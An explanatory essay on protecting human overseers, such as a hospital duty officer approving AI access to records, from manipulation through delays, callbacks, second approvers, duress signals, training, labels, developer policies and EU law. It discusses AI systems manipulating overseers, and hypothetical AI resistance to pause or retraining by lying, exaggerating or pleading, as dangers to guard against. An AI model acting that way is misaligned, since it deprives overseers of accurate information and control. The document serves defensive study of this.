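A manipulator's deadline works only if the overseer accepts it. Since October 2024, British banks that reasonably suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than the usual limit while they investigate. This gives the customer time to calm down and check the story, for example by calling the grandson who is supposedly in jail. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or late fees, so an honest customer shouldn't lose money, though a delayed house purchase can still be distressing.

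Evidence that waiting changes decisions comes mostly from other fields. Michael Luca and colleagues compared American states over several decades and estimated in 2017 that making people wait a few days for a handgun reduced gun homicides by about 17%. States that pass such laws differ in other ways, and a few days is much longer than a hospital can wait. But the estimate suggests that some people who act on a strong feeling would not if they had to wait.

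The wait should come before the overseer gives any answer. In 2009 Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely used a film clip to make people angry and then made them unfair offers of money. The angry people rejected more offers, and kept doing so after the anger had faded, apparently to stay consistent with their first decision. An overseer who has provisionally said yes may spend the wait finding reasons to confirm that answer.

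During the wait, the officer can check the story through a channel the sender doesn't control. Google reported in 2019 that asking people to confirm suspicious logins with a code sent to their phone stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Targeted attackers did better partly because they could persuade victims to pass on the code. A second channel protects much less if the target follows the attacker's instructions for using it.

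Overseers also mustn't let the sender of a request choose the channel for verifying it. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer, and suspected fraud. Fraudsters then invited the employee to a video call with convincing fakes of the officer and other colleagues, and the employee sent them about $25 million. The same year, a caller imitating Ferrari's chief executive hung up when a Ferrari executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier.

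Ringing back doesn't help when the story is true, and it delays honest senders, especially at night when nobody answers the ward phone. The hospital can shorten the delay by keeping a tested list of numbers that staff answer around the clock.

### Two people for one approval

American nuclear forces require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. An attacker would then have to manipulate two people, who probably have different weaknesses. No unauthorised launch has occurred, but nobody can tell how much this rule contributed, because the forces use many other safeguards.

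The benefit depends on the two people judging independently. In the earlier example, one responsive officer acts on 90% of genuine appeals and 60% of false ones. If two such officers judge independently and must both agree, they act on 81% of genuine appeals (0.9 × 0.9) and 36% of false ones (0.6 × 0.6). With 90 genuine appeals and 10 false ones, the total harm changes from 9 + 6*c* to 17.1 + 3.6*c*, where *c* is the harm of one successful manipulation divided by the harm of one ignored emergency. The second approver therefore reduces total harm only if *c* is above about 3.4.

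If the second officer signs whatever the first has signed, false appeals succeed as often as before and honest senders wait longer. Two officers could even do worse than one if each relaxes because the other is there. If each independently approves 80% of false appeals, 64% will get through.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. In 2021 Johanna Westbrook and colleagues published observations of nurses giving more than 5,000 doses on children's wards in Australia. When the rules required a double check, the researchers found no clear link between doing it and making fewer errors. The two nurses hardly ever checked independently, since one usually told the other what to expect. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a drug without being required to, perhaps because they did it for doses that worried them.

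A second person may help even less when both rely on a computer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that students flying a simulator in pairs were no better at catching an automated aid's mistakes than students flying alone, and a later experiment with professional pilots had a similar result. When Gaube and colleagues mapped out how people might oversee an AI hiring system, they noted that two official overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other.

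Adding more people doesn't reliably solve this. In August 2007, American airmen loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

A hospital could therefore have the second officer decide from the written facts before learning what the first one thinks. A group with several hospitals could share one second approver each night, which would cost less and make it harder for an attacker to befriend both people.

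### Signals for an overseer under threat

An officer who is being threatened may not be able to refuse safely, but could appear to cooperate while sending a duress signal. Pilots can tell air traffic control that their aircraft has been hijacked by setting the transponder to 7500. A duty officer could alert the switchboard with a prearranged, innocent-sounding request, such as asking for a colleague who doesn't exist.

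There is little evidence about how well these signals work. The Federal Trade Commission studied emergency PINs for cash machines in 2010 and found that no machine had ever used them. But false alarms are well documented. In 2019 a pilot at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport set off a hijack alarm by accident, and armed police closed off part of the terminal. At a hospital that locks its records at every signal, a false alarm could keep doctors from information they need.

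The signal is also useless to an officer who doesn't feel threatened. An officer won't think to use it when a friend of two years asks for one small favour. The signal works best against coercion, including a threat to patients, because it brings in people who may find an alternative that the officer can't see alone.

### Rotation and rest

Moving people between posts interrupts gradual manipulation. American bank regulators recommend that staff in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks off each year, because many frauds need daily attention and come to light when someone else does the work. A stand-in for the duty officer might also notice that one supplier expects unusual favours.

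Klaus Abbink tested staff rotation in a laboratory game in 2004. When players acting as officials kept changing partners, other players offered smaller bribes and the officials made fewer corrupt decisions. The game involved bribery rather than friendship, but both ways of influencing an official depend on trust that takes time to build.

Honest people build trust over time too. Unlike a newcomer, an officer who has known a ward sister for five years can tell when she is really worried. The newcomer may also be easier to fool with ordinary pressure. A hospital could rotate who approves access to the records while letting officers keep their relationships with the wards.

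Shorter shifts can reduce the mistakes overseers make when tired, but the benefit can be lost if each person has to handle more work. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found in 2004 that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than on a shorter one. But in a larger trial in children's intensive care units, also led by Landrigan and published in 2020, doctors made more serious errors on the shorter schedule. Some hospitals had given each doctor more patients on that schedule, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took this into account.

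Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and treating a miss as a reason for a break or retraining. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A hospital could send its officers a few fake appeals, but officers judged only on the fakes they fell for would learn to refuse everything, so the test would also need realistic genuine appeals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

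### The duty officer's procedure

No single measure works against every attack. The table shows how a hospital might combine them for requests to open the medication records.

| What the attacker tries | What the hospital does | Who pays if the request is honest |
|---|---|---|
| A moving story | A colleague passes on only the relevant facts | The sender, who can't speak to the officer directly |
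| A four-minute deadline | A nurse corrects the urgent dose by hand, and access waits 20 minutes | The nurse, who loses time with other patients |
| A false emergency | The officer rings the ward on a number from the hospital's own list | The ward, which has to answer |
| A long campaign to win over the officer | A second officer at another site judges separately | The second officer, whom the call wakes |
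| A threat | The officer uses the duress phrase | Staff who need the records during a lockdown |

Suppose the pharmacy software really has failed and six-year-old Maya's chart shows the wrong dose. The nurse corrects it at once, while the officer and the on-call pharmacist confirm the failure. If both officers agree, the system gets access to one ward's records until nine in the morning. The delay does Maya very little harm because her treatment never depended on the system having access.

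The phone call would confirm an accurate story about a dying child, but the colleague would have nothing to write under "what the access would change". An attacker who has actually crashed the software is harder to stop, because the request meets every condition. In that case, the most important protections are the limit to one ward and a few hours and the paper charts, which make the access less necessary.

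The hospital shouldn't use this procedure for every request. A ward that wants an extra nurse for the night would face half an hour of questions about a request that could do little harm, and staff who faced that every night would soon find ways around it.

### Training people to notice manipulation

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that training could make people resistant to persuasion, much as a vaccine makes them resistant to disease. In this method, called inoculation, the trainer warns people that someone will try to change their minds, shows them a weak version of the argument and helps them answer it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found average effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.4, a typical trained person would resist better than about 65% of untrained people.

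Overseers can become more resistant to appeals without getting better at judging them. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on games that teach people to spot fake news. They found that players became more likely to call any story false, including true ones, but no better at telling true stories from false ones. In signal detection terms, the games moved the players' threshold for calling a story false without raising their sensitivity (*d′*). A later study found that players did get better at telling them apart when the game included practice with feedback. Overseers would probably also need practice with feedback, using examples that include genuine appeals.

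Training at work has had disappointing results. In an eight-month experiment reported in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent fake phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Employees who had been trained failed the tests only 1.7% less often than those who hadn't. An officer may think harder about a request for access than about an email, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on an annual course.

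In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried teaching people how AI works by having them play the part of a language model in training for about 15 minutes. Participants did tasks ranging from predicting the next word to choosing the answer that would earn a higher reward. The exercise also showed them how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no particular cause or recommended a hotel.

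Among the 274 people analysed, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play than after the video. If half of a group would be persuaded after the video, about 37% would be after the role-play. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The payments were imaginary, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted.

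It is also unclear why the role-play worked. Participants said they understood AI better afterwards, but neither this nor their trust in AI explained who resisted. They seemed to resist both the charity and the chatbot that simply asked for their money. Among those who promised money, the role-play group promised more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $62) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). This might be a sign of better judgement, but the averages leave out everyone who refused, so they can't show that the training helped people tell good requests from bad ones.

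### Labelling manipulation as it happens

An alternative is to warn people during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. After that, labels marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could click on a label to see the phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and an explanation of what the chatbot might be trying to achieve.

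On a 100-point scale, people without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with them moved 3.3. That difference is larger than the effects researchers usually get from training. But every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how the labels would affect people's responses to honest advice. If a hospital's software wrongly labelled a nurse's alarm as emotional pressure, the officer might ignore a real emergency.

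Such mistakes would be likely with current methods. The labels in the experiment were accurate because the chatbot recorded its chosen tactic before writing each reply, and an attacker won't provide such a record. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them. A hospital could still label features that need no interpretation, such as "this is the sender's sixth message" or "nobody has confirmed this outage".

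Labels identifying the chatbot's tactics lowered people's trust in its good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. People went along with the conversation without resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. People who went along more often tended to shift further towards the harmful belief, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

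Knowing about someone's motives can even add to the pressure to comply. In 2013 Sunita Sah and colleagues found that people trusted advisers less after the advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later. An officer may find it awkward to tell a friendly colleague "I think you're manipulating me". The hospital can spare the officer that conversation by requiring a phone call for every request of this kind, whoever sent it.

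### What developers tell their models

Developers can also try to stop the AI system itself from manipulating anyone. Anthropic's constitution limits its general-purpose Claude models to emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and forbids them to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should treat it as a red flag if it is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out. Businesses that use Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against those users' interests, for instance with false urgency or threats.

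The constitution's rules on oversight allow Claude to disagree with a decision to pause or retrain it, and to say so through legitimate channels, but not to lie, manipulate or sabotage to prevent the decision. Anthropic wants this to hold even when Claude is confident that it is right, because training may have left it with mistaken values that neither it nor the company has noticed. For example, a bed-planning system built on Claude could tell the duty officer that suspending it would delay six admissions if that were true, but it couldn't exaggerate the number.

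These honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere assertions. If someone asks Claude to write a persuasive message to a duty officer, Anthropic wants it to weigh the harm the message could do. This is harder because Claude often can't verify who is asking or why. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

Anthropic advises Claude that if it finds itself persuaded that it should help someone gain outsized power, it should take this as a strong sign that somebody has manipulated it or that something else has gone wrong. Overseers could use the same advice. A duty officer who is suddenly convinced that an absolute rule doesn't apply tonight could treat the conviction as a reason to call someone. The officer might be right, but a skilled attacker would also supply a good argument for breaking the rule.

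In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The document also tells models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own. OpenAI explains elsewhere that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants them to follow a chain of command instead. A model that pursued humanity's benefit on its own might conclude that this goal justified misleading a stubborn overseer.

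In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that determines when a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Talking one duty officer into one bad approval would fall far short of this, so a hospital can't assume its staff are safe from manipulation because a model is below the threshold.

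### What European law adds

Companies can rewrite their own policies, but they have to obey the law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

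The harm may be to the manipulated person, another person or a group. The ban could therefore apply if a system deceived the officer and patients then received the wrong drugs, even if the officer was unharmed.

Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. A tired officer who feels guilty about an old mistake probably has none of these. The officer would have to rely on the general ban, and a regulator would have to show that the messages had impaired the decision. That could be difficult if each message was true and polite.

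The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the problem earlier, while companies are still developing and testing their models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce several large-scale risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation. The code lists both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets of manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

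The ban and the code might affect which system the hospital could buy and what its supplier had tested, but neither would help the officer at five in the morning. The hospital could go further in its own contract and forbid the supplier to train the system on records of which requests the officers approve.

### Machines that invite the right amount of concern

Rules against manipulation leave open how a machine should look and sound when it isn't trying to persuade anyone. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued for some years that it should invite only the concern it deserves. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), he and Jeff Sebo propose that designers make AI systems evoke emotional reactions that fit the systems' real capacities and moral status. A machine that can't suffer shouldn't whimper when someone switches it off. But it would be just as wrong to make a machine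 that could suffer look like an object without feelings, because people would then mistreat it without hesitation.

This policy would remove some false appeals before they reached an overseer. The designers of the bed-planning system would give it no first name, no face and no messages about being frightened. When the officer went to suspend it, the screen might show only which admissions were waiting and confirm that the day staff could restart it. The experiment with the industrial robot arm suggests that such details matter.

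Experts disagree with one another and with the public about which machines deserve concern, so designers who aim for a middle level of concern could be wrong in either direction. People also react differently to the same design, and some will grow fond of a machine that has no face and never talks about itself. Some users want a companion that seems alive, and it isn't obvious that a company should refuse them.

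These objections have more force for companion apps than for hospital software. A bed-planning system doesn't need to be lovable, and its designers can leave out the pleading without deciding whether it has feelings. If evidence later suggested that it had feelings, the hospital could change how it treats the system without leaving that decision to whichever officer was on duty.
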